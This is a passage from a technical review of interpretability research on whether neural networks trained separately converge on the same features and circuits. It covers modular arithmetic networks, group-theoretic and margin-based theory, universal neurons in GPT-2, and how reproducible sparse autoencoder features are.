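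Wu and colleagues evaluated the explanation by turning it into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a given network without running the network on every input. If the explanation misses something important, the guarantee will be weak or slow to compute. For S5, the program ran three times as fast as checking every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. They could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone.

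This is better evidence than a high correlation because the guarantee holds for the actual weights. However, 55% of the networks lack a guarantee of that strength. They may use the same circuit with more noise, or they may also do something else, so the result does not show that all networks trained on S5 share one circuit.

### Approximate cosets

McCracken and colleagues extended the idea of cosets to modular addition so that one description would cover Clock, Pizza and the permutation circuits. They started from the Chinese remainder theorem, which breaks a remainder into smaller ones. For example, if a number from 0 to 14 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3, it belongs to the coset {2, 5, 8, 11, 14}. If it also leaves remainder 3 when divided by 5, it belongs to the coset {3, 8, 13}. The number must then be 8, the only one in both cosets.

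This can't work exactly for a prime such as 59, which has no smaller factors, so McCracken and colleagues introduced approximate cosets. These are runs of neighbouring numbers on the circle, in the order set by a frequency. In the earlier table, only the answers 1, 4 and 5 have positive scores when k = 2, and they are neighbours in that frequency's order. When k = 3, only 1, 3 and 6 have positive scores. Only 1 is in both lists. In their account, every network takes a handful of frequencies, uses each to favour an approximate coset that contains the answer, and adds up the results.

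They proved that a few frequencies are enough. If a network uses m randomly chosen frequencies, and m grows in proportion to the logarithm of n, the right answer's score will probably exceed every other answer's by a fixed fraction of the right answer's score. By their formula, a 95% chance of a lead of at least 10% requires six frequencies for n = 59 and nine for n = 5,900. In trained networks, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of n.

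The template also requires each first-layer neuron to follow a wave that is the sum of a cosine in a and a cosine in b, both of the same frequency. McCracken and colleagues fitted such waves to the neurons of networks with one to four layers, then replaced the neurons with the fitted waves. The networks stayed accurate across a large part of the training settings they tried. Later layers of transformers also needed waves that depend on a + b.

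Networks with different architectures can learn different numbers of frequencies. A network with one hidden layer and no embeddings learns every available frequency, or 29 when n = 59. Adding another layer or trainable embeddings reduces this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

### A shared geometry

*On the geometry and topology of representations* more directly addresses the claim that Clock and Pizza are different circuits. It groups neurons by frequency and examines the shape that each group's combined signals form over all pairs (a, b). Each neuron with frequency k computes cos(2πka/n + p) + cos(2πkb/n + q), where p and q are its phases, which set where each cosine peaks.

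If p = q in every neuron, the group depends only on the sum of the two cosines and the sum of the two sines. These sums are twice the midpoint's coordinates, so the group forms the flat disc of the Pizza. If p and q are unrelated, the group depends on all four cosines and sines and forms a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Neither condition can produce the Clock's circle.

The researchers trained 703 networks of each of four designs on addition modulo 59, and also examined the Clock and Pizza networks released by Zhong and colleagues. In the released Clock network, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation within a group of neurons, and the points formed a disc. Among the newly trained networks, standard transformers and those with constant attention had nearly the same distribution of phases, mostly with p close to q. Only the design that places the two embeddings side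 by side, instead of adding them, produced a torus. Because a disc is a flattened projection of a torus, the researchers group both under one class of shapes and conclude that Clock and Pizza are no longer a counterexample to universality.

Some of this agreement follows from the design of the networks. In a network without attention, a first-layer neuron always computes a function of a plus a function of b. If both functions are waves of the same frequency, the group has to form a torus or a projection of one. If the network adds the two embeddings before the first layer, p and q have to be equal. The standard transformer is the informative case because it could have multiplied its inputs, as the Clock does, and apparently didn't. This is good evidence against the original Clock account of these networks, at least in the first layer.

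The Pizza and Clock networks share a shape in the first layer, but their outputs still differ. Zhong and colleagues measured how little the score for the right answer depends on the difference between the inputs a and b, on a scale from 0 to 1. The result was 0.17 for their Pizza network and 0.85 for their Clock network.

### Whether the unifying accounts rescue universality

Neither 2025 account restores strong universality, because neither claims that different networks learn the same frequencies. McCracken and colleagues' template starts with randomly chosen frequencies.

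A defender could reply that the choice of frequency is as trivial as the order of the neurons, but this holds only for networks that use a single frequency. If n is prime, multiplying every number by a constant turns any frequency into any other, so a network that uses k = 2 is a network that uses k = 1 with its inputs renumbered. Most networks use several frequencies. For n = 59, there are 118,755 ways to choose five of the 29 frequencies, and 4,095 remain after counting choices as the same if renumbering turns one into the other. In S5, renaming the rearrangements cannot turn a four-dimensional representation into a five-dimensional one.

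The accounts are better supported at the level of algorithms. An accurate network could fail to fit them. A network that memorised the answers, for example, would not consist of single-frequency waves, and it would lose accuracy if its neurons were replaced with such waves. The accounts would also have been wrong if the number of frequencies had grown in proportion to n. On these tests, networks with quite different designs do seem to solve modular addition in the same general way.

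However, McCracken and colleagues settled on the level of detail after seeing results. They first expected networks to use the exact Chinese remainder theorem when n has factors. The networks did favour frequencies that divide n, but they also used others that behaved in much the same way, so the researchers relaxed the definition from cosets to approximate cosets. This is a normal way to develop a theory, but modular addition can't then serve as an independent test of it. Other groups could provide one, since the researchers conjecture that approximate cosets will turn up in networks trained on any group. So far, support from other groups comes mainly from Stander and colleagues' work on S5 and S6.

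With the shared description, a researcher studying a new network knows to look for a few frequencies and where to look, but can't predict which frequencies they will find or which inputs will be hardest for the network. The difference between Clock and Pizza still matters for predicting the hardest inputs, because only a Pizza has trouble with inputs on opposite sides of the circle.

### Predicting the features before training

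*Grokking as a Subspace Search* (Jeong, Kim and Hwang, 2026) suggests that the choice of features may be less arbitrary than it looked. Jeong and colleagues used only a group's multiplication table to work out which features a network should learn. They reasoned that the embeddings should contain the whole of one or more irreducible representations, which together must distinguish all the elements of the group. For S5, the smallest solutions use one of the two four-dimensional representations, each filling 16 of the 120 available dimensions.

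Jeong and colleagues tested the predicted solutions by restricting the networks' embeddings. Without restrictions, the networks took a median of 64,050 training steps to handle unseen pairs. When the researchers restricted the embeddings to one of the predicted solutions, the median fell to 150. Restricting them to random sets of 16 dimensions did not help. The researchers also ran 163 tests with representations that do not distinguish between some elements. In these tests, accuracy stopped rising at a level that was, on average, within 3% of the value they had calculated beforehand.

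The theory does not favour either of the two smallest solutions, but all 20 untouched networks settled on the same one, which also appears in Stander and colleagues' coset circuits. This looks closer to strong universality than the varied selections in Chughtai and colleagues' 50 seeds, but Jeong and colleagues checked only which of the two candidates was stronger, while Chughtai and colleagues counted every representation with a detectable effect. In eight of the 20 networks, the predicted dimensions held only 33% to 58% of the embeddings' squared size, and the rest lay in other dimensions.

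Small changes to the starting weights also changed the outcome. A random start places about 13% of the embedding in each candidate's dimensions. Raising the losing candidate's share to 15% reversed the result in three of ten networks, and raising it to 18% reversed it in all ten. The same training procedure can therefore produce either solution, and Jeong and colleagues do not know why ordinary random starts consistently lead to one of them.

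### Limits of the toy tasks

These networks are tiny, usually with one hidden layer and between 59 and a few hundred possible values for each input, so researchers can check them on every pair of inputs. Even so, three teams analyzed networks trained on the group S5 and gave three different descriptions of what they found. A wrong explanation would be harder to detect in a larger network with no list of candidate features.

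The tasks are also unusual because they are exactly symmetric, which could make universality look either weaker or stronger than it is on other tasks. When n is prime, every frequency is equally useful, so nothing pushes separate networks to learn the same one. Photographs and text have no such symmetry. Some of their features are more useful than others, and networks might learn those more consistently than they learn particular frequencies. But a group task has few compact solutions, and a task such as recognising dogs may have many more, so finding a common algorithm for addition doesn't show that networks will share one for recognising dogs.

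The methods also rely on the symmetry. Jeong and colleagues found that when the inputs first pass through an ordinary encoder, a network that converts raw data into features, the dimensions they predict are no better than random ones. Their prediction is undefined for tasks without this kind of structure. Researchers have reported similar periodic features for numbers in language models, but those networks learned arithmetic alongside everything else.

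Each network in these experiments learned only one task. It did not have to share neurons between unrelated computations, so superposition was much less of an obstacle than it is in a network that stores thousands of features. Researchers could use the same methods to test whether networks would still learn the same algorithm for addition if it had to share limited capacity with a hundred other tasks, by training small networks on many groups at once.

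## Theoretical reasons to expect convergence or divergence

The arithmetic experiments show what small networks learn but not why. Some researchers have tried to prove that training must lead separate networks to the same features, while others have found networks that produce the same output in very different ways.

### Symmetry in the task

A network is invariant if certain changes to its input never change its output. Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues (2023), in *Harmonics of Learning*, proved that invariance can force a network to learn waves like those in the modular addition networks. The simplest case is a single neuron that receives four numbers arranged in a ring. The argument then has two premises:

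1. Moving every number one place round the ring doesn't change the neuron's output.
2. If two sets of weights have the same total size and always give the same output, one is the other multiplied by a constant. The weights are complex numbers, so the constant can be i (the square root of −1) as well as 1 or −1.

Moving the inputs one way round the ring has the same effect as moving the weights the other way. By the first premise, the moved weights give the same output as the original ones, so by the second they equal the original ones times a constant. After four moves the weights are back where they started, so the constant's fourth power is 1, and the constant must be 1, i, −1 or −i. If the first weight is 1 and the constant is i, the weights are 1, i, −1 and −i, a wave that completes one cycle round the ring. The other constants give waves of other frequencies. For more complicated groups,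 irreducible representations take the place of waves.

This supports weak universality for features, because the symmetry determines which features are possible but not which of them a network will have. To prove the strong version, in which the network must contain every possible feature, Marchetti and colleagues had to assume that the neurons' weights are all perpendicular to one another and span the whole space.

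Researchers tested the theory by training networks on pairs of inputs related by an unknown group, and recovered the correct multiplication tables for three groups of six or eight elements. But the training objective rewarded perpendicular weights, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training would produce the full list.

The theory assumes complex weights, while ordinary networks have real ones, and its result for deep networks covers only the first layer. Marchetti and colleagues don't know whether attention satisfies the second premise. The theory also assumes that shifts wrap around, but shifting a photograph pushes part of it off the edge. It doesn't yet explain Gabor filters, which cover only a small patch of the input, because the waves it predicts span the whole input.

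### Margin maximisation

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, tried to explain which features on the list a network will choose. A network's margin is the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer, on the input where that lead is smallest, for weights of a fixed total size. Their first premise, from a theorem by Wei and colleagues, is that the best solutions under a very small penalty on weight size approach the largest possible margin. The second is that only networks with particular features reach it. They proved the second for addition modulo a prime p greater than 2, under these assumptions:

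- The network has one hidden layer of at least 4(p − 1) neurons and no constant terms. It squares each neuron's input instead of applying ReLU, so the score for answer c is the sum over neurons of (u(a) + v(b))² w(c). Here u, v and w are the neuron's three lists of p weights.
- The total size of the weights is (Σ‖ω‖³)^(1/3), where ‖ω‖ is the square root of the sum of one neuron's squared weights. This total is at most 1.
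- The margin is taken over all p² pairs of inputs.

The largest possible margin is then √(2/27) / (√p (p − 1)), and every network that reaches it has two properties:

1. Each neuron uses a single frequency k, with u(a) = λcos(2πka/p + α), v(b) = λcos(2πkb/p + β) and w(c) = λcos(2πkc/p + α + β). The scale λ and the phases α and β can differ between neurons.
2. Every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 appears in at least one neuron.

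The first property holds because a neuron's contribution to the average margin depends on the product of its three lists' strengths at each frequency. Splitting its weights evenly between two frequencies would reduce that contribution by about 29%. The earlier table for addition modulo 7 helps explain the second property. For the same total weight size, the right answer's lead is 0.75 with k = 1 alone, 1.60 with k = 2 and k = 3, and 2.33 with all three, because every wrong answer then gets the same score and none comes close to the right one.

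If real networks met these assumptions, the theorem would support strong universality for features, since every network would contain every frequency. But McCracken and colleagues found every frequency only in networks with one hidden layer and no embeddings. Theory and experiment also differ for S5. Morwani and colleagues proved that a maximum-margin network contains every representation except the trivial one, yet none of Chughtai and colleagues' 50 networks learned the six-dimensional representation. Those networks don't contradict the theorem, which requires at least 1,190 neurons for S5. The S5 network that Chughtai and colleagues analysed in detail had only 128.

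Most networks also use ReLU, train on only some of the possible inputs and may never reach the best solution. Ordinary weight decay, which penalises the sum of squared weights, gives a larger penalty when the same output is spread over more neurons, whereas the theorem's measure of size does not. When Morwani and colleagues trained a ReLU network with ordinary weight decay, each neuron typically had about 90% of its strength in one frequency, instead of nearly 100%. The first property therefore seems to hold approximately when the assumptions fail, while the second often doesn't. Weak universality on these tasks thus has good theoretical support, and strong universality has much less.

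### Harder tasks and fewer solutions

Neither theorem covers networks trained on photographs or text. For those, researchers often appeal to what Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins called the contravariance principle: the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it, so any two networks that succeed are more likely to be alike. Huh and colleagues give three related arguments for their Platonic Representation Hypothesis:

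- Multitask scaling: each new task rules out some representations, so fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few.
- Capacity: if there is one best representation, larger models are more likely to be able to reach it, even if their architectures differ.
- Simplicity: a large model could fit its data in very complicated ways, but training favours simple solutions, and does so more strongly in larger models.

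The premise of the multitask argument, that fewer solutions work for many tasks than for one, is hard to dispute, but fewer solutions aren't necessarily more alike. If the solutions to one task were the numbers from 1 to 100, and a second task ruled out all of them except 1 and 100, the remaining solutions would be further apart on average. The capacity argument assumes a single best representation, and the simplicity argument fails if several solutions are about equally simple, as networks A and B for XOR were. All three arguments make it plausible that representations become more alike as models improve, but they don't show that any particular feature or circuit will recur.

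Convergence may also depend on the kind of task. Huh and colleagues accept that specialised systems might not converge, because they can take shortcuts that work only for their own task, and that limits on energy or computing power could encourage such shortcuts. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) argues that these limits could instead help convergence by removing unnecessary activity, as long as the tasks together cover the structure of the underlying data.

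### What a shared representation leaves open

Huh and colleagues also derived convergence mathematically for an idealised world made up of separate events, where each kind of data, such as pictures or words, records every event without losing information. A model learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the dot product of its representations of two observations, a and b, becomes ln[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] plus a constant, where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur close together. For example, if a and b occur together four times as often as they would by chance, the dot product is ln 4 (about 1.39) plus the constant. Because pictures and words record the same events, a model trained on pictures and a model trained on words end up with the same dot products, apart from the constant.

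Real pictures and words lose information. Huh and colleagues note that words may not convey the experience of a total solar eclipse, and a picture can hardly express "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that models can therefore agree only to the extent that their inputs share information.

Even in the idealised world, two networks with identical dot products can have different neurons, because rotating a layer's activations changes what each neuron responds to without changing any dot products. The derivation therefore supports convergence of representations only up to rotation. It supports strong universality for features only if features that differ by a rotation count as the same. It implies nothing about the circuits that compute the representation.

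### From matching layers to matching neurons

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, try to close this gap. They consider two networks whose layers match up to an affine map, meaning that one layer's values can be computed from weighted sums of the other's plus constants. Their first theorem shows that if the neurons' inputs match in this way in two neighbouring layers, the individual neurons in the earlier layer must also match, apart from order and scale. The theorem applies to neurons that the task uses. For ReLU, these are neurons whose inputs fall on both sides of zero and that the next layer depends on.

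The proof uses the bend that ReLU creates at zero. Suppose a layer in network A has two neurons with inputs x and y, so the next layer's values bend where x = 0 and where y = 0. If network B's neurons are rotated by 45 degrees, its next layer bends where x + y = 0 and where x − y = 0. An affine map can't move these bends, so the two networks' next layers can't match. Therefore, if the task needs at least 60 of a layer's 100 neurons, at least 60 of them must have a match.

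Their second theorem requires a match only at the last layer. If both networks are minimal, which roughly means that no neuron duplicates what others do, the match extends backwards to every earlier layer, except in a vanishingly small part of the space of possible weights. Two minimal networks with the same output would then have the same neurons and, up to scale, the same weights between them. This would be strong universality for both features and circuits. Even polysemantic neurons would have to combine the same meanings in both networks.

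Networks A and B for XOR have no matching neurons, but they don't contradict the theorem because they agree only on the four inputs in the table, not on the ones in between, and bends are visible only if the inputs vary continuously. Two networks that agree on every test example might also differ between those examples, in which case the theorem wouldn't apply to them either.

Transformers are a partial exception. Yamins and Nayebi find that the argument applies to attention heads and ordinary neurons but not to the residual stream, where layers match only up to an affine map. This fits McCann's finding that the residual streams of separately trained transformers differ by what look like random rotations.

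The evidence from trained networks is mixed. Yamins and Nayebi cite measurements by Thobani and colleagues on networks similar to AlexNet that differed only in random seed. Up to a linear map, the networks nearly matched before each ReLU, diverged after it, and matched again before the next. But Li and colleagues found no close match for most units in their networks' later layers. If the theory is right, either most of those units were unnecessary for the task or the layers as a whole didn't match.

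Yamins and Nayebi also cite Huang and colleagues' study of recurrent networks, which process inputs one step at a time. Harder tasks made the networks' activity more similar across seeds but their weights more different. The greater similarity in activity supports the contravariance principle. Yamins and Nayebi attribute the greater difference in weights partly to redundant or unused neurons, which their second theorem assumes are absent.

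### Networks with room to spare

A network with more neurons than it needs can compute one function in many different ways. For example, x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), so a pair of neurons can pass a number on unchanged. One network could contain such a pair in its second layer and another in its fifth, which would shift the computations in between by a layer without affecting the output. Yamins and Nayebi prove that cases like this are either impossible or extremely rare in minimal networks, so how far their result applies to trained networks depends on how close those networks are to minimal.

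They argue that real networks probably need a moderate or large share of their neurons, because tasks such as predicting text are broad and larger models keep improving. This evidence is indirect, and they propose testing the claim by removing neurons or retraining narrower networks. By contrast, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which researchers removed much of a network as a sign that only a fraction of its neurons and connections are critical.

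*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) shows how different two networks with the same output can be. The first network, which draws a nearly symmetric skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked from a set of 15. Each Picbreeder picture is the output of a small network that receives a pixel's position and returns its colour. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes, then trained a second network with the same architecture, from random weights, to draw the same skull.

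The two skulls look identical. Because the only input is a position, the researchers could also display each neuron's activations as a picture. In the evolved network, symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. Its neurons produce only 24 distinct pictures. The trained network's neurons produce a patchwork of many more, and the skull becomes symmetric only at the output. Changing single weights in the evolved network could open the mouth or make the skull wink, while in the trained network it produced meaningless distortions.

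Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network computes the same regularity separately in several places, and entangled because things that should be independent affect each other. They hypothesise that standard training tends to produce it, perhaps even in large language models. A rotation seemed unlikely to reveal hidden order in the trained network, since the disorder remained when they examined other combinations of neurons and changed the weights in random directions.

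The experiment refutes the idea that a network's output determines its features and circuits. It is weaker evidence against strong universality, because the two networks weren't trained in similar ways. One evolved through people's choices over many generations, while the other was trained by gradient descent towards a fixed target. Kumar and colleagues didn't test whether two trained networks with different seeds would be fractured in the same way, and they analysed only three pictures in depth.

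It also doesn't contradict Yamins and Nayebi, because the trained network is far from minimal and the contravariance principle predicts many solutions for a task as easy as drawing one picture. The two papers do differ on what to expect from training. The evolved network shows that the same architecture allowed a tidy solution, but gradient descent didn't find it, which is a problem for the simplicity argument, at least on small tasks.

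Training networks on two skull images, then four, then thousands would test the multitask argument directly. If the argument is right, symmetry should eventually appear in the early layers and the networks should become more alike. Kumar and colleagues propose this experiment but haven't run it, and they think more skulls might instead produce more fractured networks with smaller errors.

### Several explanations of one network

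Méloux and colleagues raise a different problem, which would remain even if two networks were identical. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then searched for every explanation that passed the usual tests. They found 85 circuits that still gave the right answer with the rest of the network removed. For each circuit, they found an average of 536 ways to read its neurons as logic gates such as AND and OR.

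They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons whose values could represent each algorithm's intermediate steps. A match counted only if intervening on a step in the algorithm and on the corresponding neurons had the same effect on the output. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, 159 in total.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first method and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, though only up to four gates. This reduction gives the multitask argument some support, but the explanations counted were of a single network, so it isn't evidence that separate networks became more alike.

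These results make it harder to test universality for circuits and algorithms. Suppose algorithms P and Q both fit one network, and Q and R both fit another. A researcher who finds P in the first and R in the second will report that the networks differ, while one who finds Q in both will report that they agree. Non-identifiability therefore isn't evidence for or against universality, but it weakens any comparison in which researchers stop at the first explanation that fits each network.

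Part of the problem is that the tests are easy to pass. A circuit may give the right answer on its own even if the full network doesn't rely on it. Méloux and colleagues discuss stricter criteria, such as accounting for every part of the network and justifying whatever an explanation leaves out. In their experiments, choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

For tiny networks, researchers could list every explanation that fits each one and compare the lists. That isn't feasible for large networks, and greater size by itself doesn't seem to narrow the valid explanations to one. When Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

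## Matching neurons and sparse features between models

Listing every explanation isn't feasible for language models, so most studies of universality in them compare smaller parts, either single neurons or sparse autoencoder features.

### Neurons that recur in GPT-2

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, chose conditions that favoured universality. They compared GPT-2 models with the same architecture and training data but different seeds, using five small models and five medium ones. If few neurons matched between these models, one would expect even fewer to match between models that differed more.

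Gurnee and colleagues ran the five models on 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) and recorded every neuron's activation. For each neuron in one reference model, they found the most correlated neuron in each of the other four, then averaged the four correlations. As a baseline, they repeated the search after replacing the neurons in each layer of the other models with random mixtures of those neurons. The mixtures carry essentially the same information, and there are as many of them as there were neurons. The difference between the two results, which they call excess correlation, therefore measures how much better real neurons match than random mixtures do.

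Gurnee and colleagues counted a neuron as universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. For example, a neuron with an average best correlation of 0.8 passes if its baseline is 0.2 but fails if its baseline is 0.4. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1.3%. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. They suggest that larger models may have fewer universal neurons, but Pythia-160M is about the same size as GPT-2 small, so size alone can't explain the gap between those two models.

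The few neurons that passed the threshold tended to match in all four comparison models. Their best correlations in the most similar and least similar models differed by only 0.105 on average, and the matching neurons were usually at a similar depth. The exact percentages are less informative because there is no principled way to choose the threshold. In the follow-up study, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 raised the share of universal neurons from 2.41% to 11.33%.

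The follow-up examined five copies of GPT-2 small a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through training. With the threshold at 0.5, the share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% to 5.56% and then 5.71%. These figures are not directly comparable with the 4.16% above, because the follow-up compared the reference model with one other model at a time instead of averaging over four. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and more than 90% in the last two layers. This is good evidence that universal neurons persist, but it doesn't show when they emerge, since most already existed at the first checkpoint.

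The researchers also tested whether the models depend on these neurons. Setting the output of all universal neurons to zero changed the models' predictions substantially, and the first-layer neurons mattered most. According to the paper, removing all the other neurons changed the predictions very little. If that is right, GPT-2 barely needs about 95% of its neurons, which is surprising enough that somebody should replicate the result before others rely on it.

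### What the shared neurons do

Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons are inactive most of the time and occasionally very active, as expected of a neuron that detects one specific thing. The inputs to other neurons typically follow a bell curve, which is closer to what a mixture of many features would produce.

The most common universal neurons respond to a particular word or part of a word. Some respond to a single letter and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. The reference model has such neurons for 18 of the 26 letters. Others respond to the previous token (for example, if it contains a comma), to position in the text, to grammatical properties such as plurals, or to topics such as places in Canada.

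Gurnee and colleagues also found that almost all universal neurons in the later layers raise or lower the probability of a coherent set of next tokens, such as the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are usually years. Among all neurons, including those without a match, neurons that raise probabilities become common after the middle of the network, but neurons that lower them outnumber them near the end. This pattern was nearly the same in all five copies of GPT-2 medium, and it also appeared in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It supports weak universality because neurons with the same roles appear at similar depths in different models, even if few individual neurons match.

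A few neurons change how confident the model is without much affecting which token it ranks highest. Just before GPT-2 computes its output, it rescales the residual stream to a standard size. If a neuron adds a large amount in a direction that isn't used to compute the output, the rescaling shrinks everything else. For example, if two tokens have scores of 3 and 1, their probabilities are 88% and 12%. If the rescaling halves the scores, the probabilities become 73% and 27%. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed the effect by fixing one such neuron at increasingly high activations. They found these neurons in one copy of each size of GPT-2, so it is less clear whether every copy has them.

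### Why counting neurons is misleading

The low share of universal neurons does not show that the models have different features. Because of superposition, two models can have exactly the same features but combine them differently in their neurons. If each neuron's activation is the sum of five unrelated features of equal strength, and a neuron shares only one of them with its best match, their correlation is 0.2. If this were true of every neuron, none would pass Gurnee and colleagues' test, even though both models had all the same features.

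The count can also be too high. The researchers found 105 neurons that respond to the beginning of a text, and each universal one adds to the total even if they all represent the same feature. Very few of these near-duplicates have the same weights, so the researchers suspect that some of them differ in the rarer things they respond to.

The 1% to 5% figure therefore estimates how often separate models represent the same feature with a single neuron. It is strong evidence against universality for neurons, but it does not show whether the features themselves recur across models. Gurnee and colleagues similarly conclude that individual neurons are the wrong unit for studying most of a network's behaviour.

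### How researchers match sparse features

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which measures how active each feature is, and a decoder, which stores the direction that each feature adds to the reconstruction. Comparing two autoencoders usually involves four steps:

1. Train an autoencoder on each set of activations.
2. Score the similarity of every pair of features. If both autoencoders describe the same layer of the same network, the score can be the cosine between the decoder directions. Directions from separate networks may differ by a rotation, so researchers can instead correlate the features' activations on the same text.
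3. Pair the features, either by giving each feature its nearest counterpart or by finding the one-to-one assignment with the highest total similarity.
4. Count the pairs whose similarity is above a threshold, often 0.7.

The choice in step 3 can change the result. Suppose feature A₁ has a similarity of 0.9 with B₁ and 0.6 with B₂, while A₂ has a similarity of 0.85 with B₁ and 0.1 with B₂. If each feature takes its nearest counterpart, both match B₁ and both pass. The best one-to-one assignment pairs A₁ with B₂ and A₂ with B₁, for a total similarity of 1.45, and only A₂ passes. In practice, the choice may rarely matter. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the sets of matched features from the two methods overlapped by 98%.

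The choice of similarity score matters more. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove that two features can have the same direction but never be active together, or always be active together but have perpendicular directions. They also compare how removing each feature changes the output. If the output depends linearly on the layer, the similarity of the two effects is the similarity of the features' activations multiplied by the cosine between the output changes that their directions produce. For example, values of 0.6 and 0.9 give a similarity of 0.54. So in this simplified case, two features that are often active at different times can't have very similar effects, however close their directions are.

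Several groups have used sparse autoencoders to argue for universality across language models. Lan and colleagues (2024) reported that the spaces spanned by sparse autoencoder features are similar in different models, as Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) note in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. Wang and colleagues (2024) identified corresponding features in language models with different architectures. Corresponding features are stronger evidence than similar spaces, since many different sets of features can span the same space, but only if they match much better than features from untrained models.

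### Two dictionaries for the same network

Any comparison between models also has to account for unreliable autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that autoencoders trained on the same activations from the same network can learn substantially different features when only the seed changes, so those differences came from the autoencoders rather than the network.

Gerasimov and colleagues measured how consistently features reappear by training 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, with the same data in the same order but different starting weights. Each autoencoder had 16,384 features. For every feature in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. In their main set-up, the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the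 others and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

The result depended heavily on the design of the autoencoder. In the table, "L1 penalty" refers to the design described earlier, which penalises the use of many features at once. TopK keeps only a fixed number of the most active features for each token, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation cutoff for each feature.

| Design | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
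|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |

All four rows describe the same layer of the same network, so a researcher could report more or less agreement by choosing a different design. The most reproducible design also reconstructed the activations least accurately. Longer training improved stability only up to a point, and about 8% of the features in the main TopK set-up were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

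Most of what the autoencoders captured was in the stable features. Removing them damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to surface features of the text, such as word fragments. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatically generated descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

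Gerasimov and colleagues argue that unstable features are not just noise, because the features hardly ever reappear individually but together occupy roughly the same subspace in every run. To show how this could happen, the researchers built artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Their autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but the features they found in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. The data contained the plane but did not determine which directions within it the autoencoder should choose.

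This explanation is plausible for GPT-2, though the evidence is less precise than in the artificial case. GPT-2's unstable features have an effective dimension of around 60% of the layer's width, and finding the same large subspace twice is much easier than finding the same plane twice. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

The strongest control was to repeat the experiment on GPT-2 with random weights, where the share of stable features fell sharply. The high agreement on the trained model therefore reflects something GPT-2 learned, but it doesn't show that a separately trained GPT-2 would have learned the same thing.

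### How much data, and how much of a match

Training on too little data can also cause autoencoders to learn different features. Ghosh and colleagues trained autoencoders on activations from between 5 million and 50 million tokens in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, and compared each with one trained on 500 million. They counted a feature as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions were both matched to the same feature in the other autoencoder, each with a cosine similarity above 0.7. For one TopK-style design, the share of such features was 2% with 5 million tokens, 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million. At 50 million tokens, reconstruction was often nearly as good as at 500 million, so accurate reconstruction does not guarantee reproducible features.

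These figures may still overstate agreement between seeds. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe in detail, the features had the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the autoencoders had started from unrelated weights.

Suvorikova and colleagues question whether a match should be all or nothing. They weight each feature by its average squared activation, then redistribute one dictionary's total weight over the other's in the way that minimizes a total penalty, which is higher when weight moves between features that are active on different text. In two autoencoders trained on a tiny model of children's stories, a pair of features both responded most to "mom", "dad" and "my". The method assigned 98.75% of the first feature's weight to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second feature's weight. The second feature therefore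 had about 1.8 times the weight of the first, and much of it corresponded to other features, which a yes-or-no test would not have shown.

Agreement also depended on the text. The same autoencoders for this model disagreed 2.6% more on stories about families than on stories about animals. The researchers did not find a consistent difference in larger models, but two studies that use different text could still report different levels of agreement for the same pair of dictionaries.

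### Removing matched features

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matched features have the same effect on a model's output. Li used two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, and again compared autoencoders that differed only in seed. The test removes a feature from one layer, runs the rest of the network and records the change in the output, then does the same with the feature's match from another autoencoder. The pair passes if the distance between the two changes is at most half the size of the first. For example, two equally large changes pass if the cosine between them is at least 0.875.

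Li first tested 2,560 matched pairs in each of three settings. After seeing the results, Li added a control that paired each feature with the match of another feature from the same autoencoder, and ran it on new images.

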